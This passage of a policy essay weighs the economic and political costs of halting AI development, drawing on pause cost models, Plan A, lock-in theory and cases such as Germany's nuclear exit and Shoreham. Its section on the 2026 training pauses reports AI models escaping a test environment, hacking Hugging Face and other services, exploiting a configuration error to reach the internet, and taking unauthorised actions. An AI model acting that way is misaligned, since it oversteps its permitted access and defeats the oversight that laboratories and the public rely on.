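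Such a market has no precedent, so the evidence on demand consists of models and judgement. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), an essay by the investor Peter McCluskey, models a two-year pause enforced by an international agency from the start of 2028. He assumes that spending on training falls by 90% and that the spare computing power then becomes cheaper, which increases its use for inference. In his median case, AI revenue falls from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, when it would have reached $1.52 trillion without the pause.

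If revenue stayed level and no new data centres opened, existing ones would stay in business. But companies would enter the pause with chips on order. If those chips raised capacity by 63% in 2028, the growth rate McCluskey assumes for that year when demand is unlimited, each unit of computing would bring in about 40% less. The campus would then lose between $13.2 billion and $17.0 billion, roughly half of its remaining value. This estimate is rough because McCluskey forecasts the revenue of a high-growth segment of AI, not the rent that chips earn.

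He estimates that shareholders would lose much more than you would expect from his revenue figures. Hyperscalers' shares would fall by 34% at once and chipmakers' by 56%, while the frontier laboratories would lose 69% of their value. Most of the lost value is growth that investors expected but that has not happened yet. Lengthening the pause from one year to four would only increase the fall in hyperscalers' shares from 33.7% to 36.7%. The period after the pause matters more, because he expects regulation to keep slowing progress once training resumes.

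*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* also tests how far the result depends on future AI models. Hyperscalers' shares fall by 26.3% even if only a quarter of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training, and by 38.9% if four fifths of it does. All these figures come from a scenario in which, without a pause, economic growth climbs to 30% a year by 2040. McCluskey presents this as what markets might believe in 2028, not as his own forecast. Investors who expected less from AI would lose less from a pause.

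Which of these losses one counts matters for premise 2. A campus that switches from training to inference may keep half or more of its value while its owner's shares fall by a third, because the share price also includes expected profits from unbuilt data centres. Those profits are part of what a halt would cost, and shareholders would fight for them, but they are not part of the buildout's existing value.

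Prices would also depend on which countries had stopped. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Customers might then leave American models for better foreign ones. That would threaten the laboratories more than the chip owners, who could host foreign models if the law allowed it and the developers released them. Under an international agreement, no rival could offer a better model, but laboratories with similar products might undercut each other. Lower prices would reduce their profits but increase customers' use of computing.

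A research ban might support demand for chips in one respect. Algorithmic progress reduces the computing each answer requires, so without it the same customers would need more chips. Owners could also sell spare capacity for longer "reasoning", but Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor this if it makes models dangerous. Regulators might then restrict one of the more promising uses for idle chips.

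### The training pauses of 2026

Two leading laboratories stopped some of their training for a time in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, though it allowed a limited form of such work again fairly quickly. It also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. The suspension lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

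OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on its commercial products. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. By then it had barred its training systems from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

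Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

OpenAI's pauses support one part of the reassurance about inference. The company could stop particular training runs while it went on serving customers, so in practice training can be halted separately from inference, at least where the operator wants to do so. OpenAI also says its new monitoring system takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. A laboratory has to pay for that computing, but for the owner of the chips it is extra demand, so a halt that required similar monitoring everywhere would keep some spare capacity busy.

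The pauses are much weaker evidence about what a halt would cost. Two weeks of complete idleness would have lost our campus about $0.3 billion of quasi-rent, compared with $28.2 billion in a permanent shutdown. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure and does not say how many chips stood idle. The idle time may not have cost the chips' owners anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and a tenant that stops training for two weeks normally still owes the rent.

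Everyone also expected training to resume, so neither laboratory had reason to give up its leases and chip buyers had no reason to cancel orders. In a compulsory halt of several years, leases would expire and owners would have to decide whether new chips were worth buying for inference alone. The laboratories also chose what to stop and when, whereas a government might forbid the work they valued most.

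In one respect, though, a voluntary pause is harder on a company than a compulsory one, because a laboratory that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A law that stopped every American laboratory on the same day would remove their fear of falling behind each other, but not of falling behind China.

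### Plan A, a slowdown that keeps building

Some advocates of restraint would let the buildout continue. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on Plan A, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the plan, companies would create it in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

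According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Companies keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend years working out how to make more powerful systems safe. Plan A is therefore a slowdown for most of its course, and only this later pause is a halt.

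Chips would hold their value well under such a plan, because companies would keep training and the economy would use more AI every year. Kokotajlo suggests some smaller steps he would like first, including limits on how companies divide their computing, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. A rule like that would keep the chips in use and mostly change what they are used for.

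American buildings might sit idle if their chips had to move abroad. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a version of the plan in which nearly all American data centres move to Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones move to Canada. If the owner of our campus had to ship its chips abroad after three years, it could lose up to $12.2 billion on the buildings and power works it left behind, and it would need new ones there. The county would lose the jobs and tax revenue even though the industry kept growing.

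Kokotajlo also wants governments to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, so that nobody gains from having waited. Lenders financing new construction would presumably charge for that risk or ask the governments to insure it.

### Why large sites help enforcement

Plan A and the MIRI agreement both depend on finding the chips, which is easier when large data centres hold most of them. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that such data centres hold about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI. Scher and colleagues propose using electricity consumption, supply-chain records, inspections and whistleblowers to find unreported chips.

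Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $41 million to $410 million for our campus. Kokotajlo would like engineers to develop retrofit kits that restrict an existing data centre to inference. Such a kit could save the owner a large part of the $28.2 billion that a shutdown would destroy.

The loss from a halt depends partly on preparation, because the equipment is not ready yet. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. A government that ordered a halt before then would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres or switch the chips off until the equipment arrived. Switching them off would cost the campus around $8 billion a year.

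Concentration makes a halt more likely to work, because data centres are easier to police than a technology that anyone can use at home. A president who doubted that a ban could be enforced would have less reason to take on the industry. Concentration does not reduce the political damage owners could do to a government, but a halt that works has a larger benefit to weigh against that damage.

The advantage has limits, because further construction before a halt could also increase the number of hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever better successors. But Barnett warns that a large enough absolute number of hidden chips could defeat the regime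 even if most chips were easy to track. If the fleet grew fourfold before an agreement and 1.5% of it still escaped detection, secret projects would have four times as much computing power.

### The dry tinder objection

Forethought raises a different worry about letting construction continue. Plan A holds back software while total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so if the agreement then broke down, everyone would start racing again with far more hardware.

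The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If a halt collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough hardware to start one, so each would have more reason to fear that another might go first.

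Under Plan A, each country would destroy the other's data centres if it caught the other cheating. Forethought doubts that this would work. The victim would have to detect the violation, act within days and accept the loss of its own data centres in return, and the cheater could copy its models elsewhere before the attack. The full plan also requires destroying chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would mean most of the physical economy. Presidents change, public support may fade, and Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on chip exports. Forethought expects the pressure against destroying so much valuable property to be orders of magnitude greater than Nvidia's lobbying.

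A slowdown could create its own lock-in, because a government that let the fleet grow to make restraint affordable might later be unwilling to remove the hardware. The same objection applies to the MIRI agreement if companies keep building data centres for inference, since those chips could be switched to training if the agreement failed. Measures that cost owners less therefore tend to leave more computing power available for a later race.

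Forethought would instead start with a ban on new computing and chip factories while software improves slowly. This would affect data-centre owners much as a construction moratorium would. Forethought's main argument is that governments could easily allow more data centres later but would find it very hard to get rid of existing ones.

There are good reasons to hesitate over this alternative. Forethought itself thinks progress is probably safer when it comes from more computing than from better software, since developers can more easily follow the written reasoning of large models. New algorithms are also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects, although better security would help. These concerns resemble the ControlAI complaint that a construction moratorium would push money into algorithms.

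The speed of an intelligence explosion may also matter less than what people know about controlling AI when it begins. If a slowdown gave researchers ten more years to learn how to control AI, the world might be safer despite the extra hardware. Forethought accepts that its objection matters little to anyone who thinks an explosion would almost certainly be fatal at any speed. The objection is strongest for people who think the present danger is moderate and that a shortage of computing might prevent an explosion, because on that view a failed slowdown could create a new risk.

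## Lock-in in theory and in earlier cases

Forethought's claim that governments would find it very hard to get rid of existing data centres is a claim about lock-in. Economists and political scientists have debated for forty years when such claims hold. Their theories explain how a choice can become harder to reverse and why owners fight some policies so fiercely. But heavy investment does not always prevent a reversal. Governments have closed working nuclear plants, abandoned a half-dug particle accelerator and ended production of a profitable family of chemicals.

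### Path dependence, sunk cost, habit and dependence

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that people now apply the term to almost any process in which they find, or claim to find, evidence of increasing returns. Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it.

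In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) distinguishes a broad and a narrow meaning of path dependence. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones, perhaps by provoking a reaction against them. In the narrow sense, each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the path becomes harder to leave. Pierson uses the narrow sense, and the lock-in argument depends on it too. The anger over data centres in the November election would be path dependence only in the broad sense, because it was a reaction against the buildout.

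Pierson illustrates the narrow meaning with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. After a hundred draws, one more ball changes the proportions by less than a percentage point. The proportions settle at a level that nobody could have predicted at the start.

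Lock-in is easy to confuse with three other reasons for carrying on:

- A sunk cost stops growing once the owner has spent the money, and a single purchase becomes easier to abandon as the asset wears out.
- Habit keeps people doing something because they do not reconsider it. They might lose very little by changing.
- Dependence means that users would lose a service they value, such as a hospital that uses an AI model to read scans.

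In lock-in, the steps already taken raise the cost of leaving. A halt to AI would cost more as the buildout grew, but only because companies kept buying chips, and they decide each year whether to buy more.

### How increasing returns trap a market

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what happens when two technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it. He published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis, who criticise his conclusions, reprint a table of payoffs from the 1989 article. Part of the table appears below.

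| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person to choose would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so takes A. The next finds A slightly better than before and B no better, and also takes A. After a hundred people have done this, a newcomer gets 20 from A and still only 4 from B. If the first hundred had all taken B, the newcomer would get 34 from it, so the group has ended up with the worse technology even though each person chose sensibly.

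Escaping also becomes more expensive, so a subsidy that would have been ample at the start is too small later. Suppose a government pays newcomers the difference between A and B until B can compete unaided. At the start, it must pay 20 people a total of 63. After 50 people have adopted A, it must pay 37 people a total of about 207, and after 100 have, it must pay 54 people about 435.

Arthur's main model adds chance. Half the adopters prefer technology A, half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. If each person's preference is worth 3 points and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology, then once either technology is four adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other one choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. This takes 16 choices on average. Which technology wins depends on the order in which early adopters happen to arrive.

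Under diminishing returns, each new adopter makes a technology less attractive, perhaps by driving up the price of what it needs. People then turn to the technology that is behind, and the two share the market. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, where dams become more expensive as the good sites run out. He expects most ways of generating electricity to meet diminishing returns eventually.

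The AI buildout has both increasing and diminishing returns. Chips become more useful as engineers write more software for them, and a region with several data centres attracts contractors who know how to build more. But data centres also compete for electricity, land, transformers and customers, which makes each additional campus less attractive. The model therefore does not show that the buildout must reinforce itself.

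Arthur's theory of lock-in leaves open the possibility that a government could halt AI. He finds that small taxes and subsidies fail once a market has settled. He adds that a large enough subsidy can swing the whole market, and a law can do the same by changing everyone's choice at once. His first example is the side of the road on which people drive, where nobody can gain by switching alone. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country moved to the right overnight. Voters had rejected the change in a referendum twelve years earlier.

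### Why politics may be slower to correct itself

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets. He takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work on technology and finds each in politics. First, large set-up costs give people a reason to stay with what they have built. Second, practice makes them better at using it. Third, the benefits often rise when others make the same choice. Fourth, people try to back the likely winner, which helps it win.

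The last of these applies directly to a halt. If investors expect no government to stop AI development, they build more, which makes a halt more expensive and their expectation look wiser. If they expected a halt in 2029, they would build less and have less to lose when it came. Either belief could be partly self-fulfilling. An early announcement might therefore make a halt cheaper, but only if investors believed it.

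Politics also lacks some of the forces that correct mistakes in markets. A company with a better product can take customers from a worse one, but voters cannot try out two national policies side by side. Pierson writes that politicians have short time horizons and that constitutions tend to favour whatever is already in place. The disadvantages of a halt would be felt at once, while any benefits would come later. Opponents of the buildout also need to pass a law, while its supporters need only block one, and at present they could rely on a presidential veto. Once Congress had enacted a halt, the same bias towards existing policy would protect it.

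Gregory Unruh brought the technical and political sides together in his 1999 doctoral thesis and a 2000 article, *Understanding Carbon Lock-in*. He argued that industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels, even when cleaner technologies were available and sometimes cheaper, because technology and institutions had grown up together. As a power network expands, the government begins to regulate it to keep supply safe and universal. People arrange their lives around it, which gives companies and officials a reason to expand it further. Unruh called the result a techno-institutional complex. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, write that infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investments hold it in place.

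AI might become part of such a complex if utilities plan around data centres and offices reorganise their work around AI models. The comparison is limited, partly because a power station can run for forty years, far longer than AI chips. A household that gives up coal power also needs another source of electricity, whereas one that keeps today's AI model needs no substitute for the more capable model that a halt prevented.

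Gui and Dai also ask why energy transitions happen at all if lock-in is so strong. Because such transitions do occur, an account of politics that explains only why nothing changes must be incomplete.

### Owners on both sides

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, by Colgan, Green and Hale, divides asset owners into two groups. Some hold assets that worsen climate change, such as oil fields, and others hold assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal houses. Assets here include workers' skills as well as property. A policy that protects one group's assets usually lowers the value of the other's. Each group's political power grows with the value of what it owns, so the balance of power between them can change.

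That means the conflict changes over time. If a government restricts emissions, oil fields lose value and their owners have less money and influence to fight the next restriction. If it doesn't, owners of coastal property lose more each year, and some of them start to organise. Either side can gain a self-reinforcing lead, and if neither does, policy may swing back and forth.

How hard an owner fights depends partly on whether the asset has other uses. A bank can sell its oil shares in a day, but an oil company cannot turn a refinery into something else. Selling an asset does not remove the opposition, because the buyer has the same interest in protecting it. Colgan and colleagues call a conflict "existential" when someone could completely lose something of central importance, and they expect such conflicts to be harsher than ordinary arguments over shares of a budget.

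These distinctions suggest that a halt would affect seemingly similar owners differently. A hyperscaler with a large advertising or retail business would survive even a full shutdown, while a company that only rents out AI chips might need the inference income that a compute limit would still allow to survive. On this account, the form of the halt should affect how strongly owners resist it as much as the size of the buildout does.

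People who might favour a halt also have assets to protect. Translators, programmers and actors hold skills that better AI could make worthless, and people who fear a catastrophe think everything they own is at risk. But these losses are spread over millions of people, and many are uncertain. Following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, Colgan and colleagues expect such dispersed groups to need an organiser, such as a campaign group, before they have much effect. In climate politics, they write, fossil-fuel companies organised first. The other side later gained wealthy members too. In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris climate agreement.

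The account suggests that a halt to AI, once begun, would be easier to sustain than a halt to oil production. Oil reserves keep their potential value for decades, so their owners have a reason to keep lobbying for a reversal. After a six-year shutdown, the owners of AI chips would have little left to defend except buildings, grid connections and the prospect of restarting.

Owners may also accept a policy that compensates them. Colgan and colleagues think scholars have paid too little attention to compensation within countries, although they warn that bargaining over it can fail. In a later book, *Existential Politics*, Green criticises carbon pricing and offsets for catering to owners. She would use tax, finance and trade rules to create more owners of green assets. A rough equivalent for AI would be to favour companies that profit under a halt, such as those that run existing models or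 make monitoring equipment.

Colgan and colleagues treat asset values only as a first approximation. Norway produces a lot of oil but is still fairly favourable to climate policy. They attribute this partly to its culture and partly to its decision to move its oil wealth into a fund that can invest elsewhere.

### Whether the path is worth leaving

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters but dispute how often it traps people in something bad. Many choices persist because they were good ones. Others turn out badly because nobody could have known better at the time, which is regrettable but not a failure of the system. They count lock-in as a failure only if people knew of a better alternative and could have reached it for less than it was worth. The economist Oliver Williamson calls this standard "remediability", and it includes the administrative cost of the remedy.

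They think such failures are rare in markets because somebody can profit from fixing them. In the table's example, if a hundred people will eventually adopt one technology or the other, choosing B over A makes them better off by about 14 each, or 1,400 in all. A company that owned B would therefore spend 63 to win over the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. If adopters can foresee the size of the market, they may choose B without being paid. If hardly anyone is left to choose, switching from A to B would not repay the cost, so staying with A is not a mistake.

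Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples of lock-in. Many writers, including Arthur, have cited the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior design that survived because everybody had learned it. They traced most claims for its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, to August Dvorak's own writings. A US Navy study that favoured the Dvorak keyboard was run by Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander. Other tests found little or no advantage.

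By their standard, the buildout has caused a damaging lock-in only if a halt is feasible and worth its full cost, not merely costly. Someone who thinks advanced AI carries little risk will conclude that resistance from data-centre owners prevents an expensive mistake, while someone who expects a catastrophe will see the same resistance as the worst kind of lock-in. They can still agree that the buildout makes a halt politically harder, and the five premises amount to no more than that. The objection therefore does not refute the argument, but it does remove the disapproval that the word "lock-in" usually implies.

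The optimism about self-correction applies less well to halting AI. Nobody could recover the cost of a halt by selling safety to those who wanted it, because the absence of a dangerous AI system would protect everyone, including people who had paid nothing. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets and that bad arrangements may last there. Pierson emphasises this gap. He adds that even an unforeseeable mistake matters in explaining why a society took one path rather than another.

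### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's four large nuclear operators twice failed to prevent the early closure of their reactors. In 2000 they agreed with a government of Social Democrats and Greens to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation, and parliament wrote the agreement into law in 2002. Each plant received a quota of electricity that it could still produce. The operators gave up the prospect of running the reactors longer, and in return the government let them operate undisturbed until closure. They had long since recovered most of the construction money, so they were defending quasi-rent.

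They kept lobbying, and in late 2010 a conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel took the oldest reactors off the grid, and within weeks the Greens won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to close eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

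The operators sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law and found that it was not an expropriation. But it required compensation for electricity quotas from 2002 that some companies could no longer use, and for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension. After further litigation, the government and the companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, received €1.425 billion and dropped an international arbitration claim. RWE received €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. Under a separate agreement, the operators paid about €24 billion into a public fund in 2017, and the state took over the storage of their waste.

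The settlement was about a tenth of what the owner of the one-gigawatt AI campus described earlier would lose if it were shut down after three years of operation. It was so small partly because reactor owners had known since 2000 that the exit was coming and had time to earn their money back. The extension made the exit more expensive because companies had a few months to invest on a promise that parliament then withdrew. AI chips would need much less notice than reactors, perhaps six years instead of 32.

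### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in an 87-kilometre ring tunnel beneath Waxahachie, Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an expected cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had risen to about $11 billion, the government had spent around $2 billion, and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

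Physicists, contractors, the Texas delegation in Congress and President Clinton all defended the Superconducting Super Collider. The House had voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate had rescued it. In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 against further construction money, and this time the Senate gave way. Congress provided $640 million to close the site. Texas had put several hundred million dollars into the project and recovered part of it in a settlement. Around 2,000 people lost their jobs.

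Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb describe rising costs, poor management, a lack of foreign partners and the end of the Cold War in *Tunnel Visions* (2015), their history of the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and many new members had promised to cut spending. Taxpayers across the country were funding a project whose benefits were concentrated in one state.

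About 18% of the collider's cost had been spent, compared with 16% for the partly built AI campus, so stopping either would save most of the money. But cancelling the collider saved public money, whereas stopping a private data centre would save the owner's money and reduce the Treasury's tax revenue. The collider also had no customers or shareholders. It is therefore good evidence that politicians can abandon a project despite sunk costs, but tells us little about whether they can defeat the owners of a profitable asset.

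### Shoreham, the plant that never opened

In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, that was expected to cost about $70 million. By the time it was ready, the cost had risen to about $5.5 billion. That is very roughly $15 billion in today's money, or over a third of the price of a one-gigawatt AI campus. The plant ran only in tests, at no more than 5% of full power.

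Suffolk County stopped the Shoreham nuclear plant by refusing to cooperate in emergency planning. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each reactor. In 1983 the county concluded that it could not safely evacuate people from a long, narrow island with crowded roads, and it refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The federal government sided with the plant's owner and in 1987 changed its rules so that a plant could get a licence without local cooperation. By then the Chernobyl disaster had further hardened public opposition. Joan Aron's *Licensed to Kill?* (1997) is a history of this struggle between federal regulators and local governments.

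The company fought for six years and came close to bankruptcy. In 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, in return for electricity price rises of about 5% a year over the following decade. The regulators granted a full-power licence that April, too late to change the outcome. The deal rescued shareholders and left customers paying for a plant that had given them almost no electricity.

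Shoreham is the most like a finished data centre of the four cases, because nearly all the money had been spent and the plant was ready to earn revenue. Its history counts against the idea that a completed project cannot be stopped. It also counts against treating federal support as decisive, since the county had a power that the federal government could not easily take away. Local governments have some similar powers over new data centres, but none that would stop a company from training a model in another state.

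The owner stopped resisting once somebody else agreed to pay under the settlement. The people who paid were numerous, poorly organised and in many cases glad to see the plant close. A government could arrange an AI halt in the same way, but it would need much more money.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science and opposed limits for more than ten years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

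Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and promised to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided on a full phase-out, which they later brought forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received help from a fund that has since collected more than $4 billion. Parties to the protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, so a producer could gain little by moving there.

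DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support controls early. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell substitutes. In March 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. American regulators gave production quotas to existing producers, who could profit from the higher prices that scarcity brought until Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the prospect of regulation encouraged the search for alternatives.

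Advocates of an AI treaty often cite this success. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Scher (2025) lists it among several precedents but warns that the AI industry is much larger. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion, and calls the difference something like one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold.

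Those two figures in fact differ by a factor of 400, but one is a year's sales and the other is a company's market value, which reflects all the profits investors expect it ever to make. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, 13 times the $10 billion CFC figure before adjusting for inflation. The CFC figure may also be too high. If DuPont's $600 million represented about a quarter of world production, as accounts of the industry suggest, the chemicals themselves sold for nearer $2.4 billion.

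The equipment that used CFCs is a better comparison for lock-in. In the 1980s, industry representatives, who had a reason to choose a high number, said Americans owned about $135 billion of it, perhaps $390 billion in today's money. The technology companies' assets, some of which are unrelated to AI, were roughly estimated earlier at $1.7 trillion, or about four times as much.

The Montreal Protocol limited the production of new CFCs but let people keep the equipment that used them. Owners could refill their refrigerators from stocks and recycled gas or convert them to another refrigerant. A compute limit that exempts inference would treat existing chips in a similar way. Unlike DuPont, however, the companies affected would not have a new product to sell in place of the old one.

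### What varied between the cases

The table sets the four cases beside a halt in AI development.

| | German reactors | Super Collider | Shoreham | CFCs | An AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Smaller accelerators | Other power plants | New chemicals, often from the same firms | Existing models |
| Who received money | Utilities | Contractors, Texas | The utility, from its customers | Poorer countries | Undecided |
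| Who stood to lose most | Four companies | One region, physicists | One company | A few producers, many users | A few large firms, many lenders and suppliers |
| Visible danger | Fukushima | None | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Hacking incidents, no catastrophe |
| Foreign rival | Little at stake | European physicists | None | Other producers, bound by treaty | China |

Losses were fairly concentrated in all four cases, but the owners still lost or gave in. Concentration helped them organise, as Colgan and colleagues would expect, but it also gave governments somebody to bargain with. The Long Island utility accepted price rises, German operators at first accepted a long period of notice, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. All three could still earn money after agreeing. The collider had no private owner to buy off. This suggests that the terms of an AI halt could matter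 as much as the money already invested, and that a measure that left inference running would have a better chance than a shutdown.

Substitutes made the losses bearable for everyone else. Germans still had electricity, and refrigerators still kept food cold. Any halt short of a shutdown would similarly leave AI users with today's services, but investors would have no substitute for the growth they expect from better models.

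Three of the four decisions followed a frightening event. After Fukushima, a government that had just sided with the operators reversed its policy, so visible danger can overcome an organised industry very quickly. The breakouts of 2026 made news and led laboratories to pause some training, but they killed nobody. An AI accident that was severe but left time to respond might have an effect like Fukushima's. Some who want a halt fear that the first severe accident would come too late.

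The greatest difference between these cases and AI is foreign rivalry. Germany's neighbours gained no power over it by keeping their reactors. Congress let Europe take the lead in particle physics because losing that lead threatened nobody's security. Many officials believe that the leading country in AI could gain a lasting military advantage. The CFC treaty used trade restrictions and aid to address a milder form of this problem, but its negotiators did not have to convince two hostile powers that neither was secretly making CFCs.

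It also matters whether an industry is growing or shrinking. No new German reactor had started up since 1989, and American utilities had stopped ordering nuclear plants a decade before the Shoreham settlement. Both industries were defending old assets and had few new investors to recruit, whereas AI companies are still expanding fast. CFC producers are a better comparison in this respect because their sales were growing when governments acted, but CFCs were a small part of what they sold.

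The four cases show that governments can abandon such investments, and they suggest which conditions help. They cannot be used to estimate a success rate, especially since they were selected and all four ended in abandonment. A fair estimate would also have to include projects that survived, such as Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In 1964 a new British government wanted to withdraw from the project, when most of the money was still unspent. But the treaty with France had no exit clause, ministers feared that the French would sue, and the two countries finished the plane.

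## Federal support and how firmly each kind commits the country

American federal support for the buildout varies in how firmly it commits the government, and not all of it is as binding as the Concorde treaty was. The next president can ignore a predecessor's speech, but a signed federal loan may run for decades.

Under Premise 1, federal support makes the buildout larger, earlier or harder to reverse, and it can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a thirty-year loan may pay for a power line that the utility would have built anyway. A tax break that Congress could repeal next year may already have persuaded a company to buy more chips.

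### What each kind of support leaves behind

The table sorts federal measures by what remains if policy changes.

| Kind of support | Who receives what | Withdrawal for future projects | Withdrawal for existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and pledges | Companies get political backing | Immediate | Nothing to withdraw |
| Faster permits | Developers save months or years | By order or rule, or by Congress if a statute grants them | Difficult since the law of December 2026 |
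| Leases of federal land | Developers get a site | Immediate | Depends on the lease, and may bring a claim for damages |
| Grid rules | Data centres get quicker connections | After a new proceeding | Rare after both sides sign a connection agreement |
| Tax relief | Profitable buyers of equipment pay tax later | By Congress | Very unlikely, because companies keep past deductions |
| Loans and guarantees | Mostly power companies get cheaper credit | Immediate | Only before the government signs, or if the borrower breaches the terms |
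| Ownership stakes | Companies get capital and the state gets shares | Immediate | By selling the shares |

In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with Trump beside them, announced Stargate, the best-known AI project with White House backing. They planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Trump offered emergency declarations to help them get electricity, but the money was to come from private investors, so a later president would have no federal investment in Stargate to withdraw.

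By July 2026, 187 utilities, electric cooperatives and developers, along with 23 governors, had joined the White House pledge to keep data centres' grid costs off other customers' bills. POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* describes the commitments as voluntary and non-binding.

Such statements may still lead companies to build more, because investors who hear a president defend the industry may conclude that no halt is coming.

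### The order of July 2025

Trump's main order on data centres, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 23 July 2025), works almost entirely by instructing agencies.

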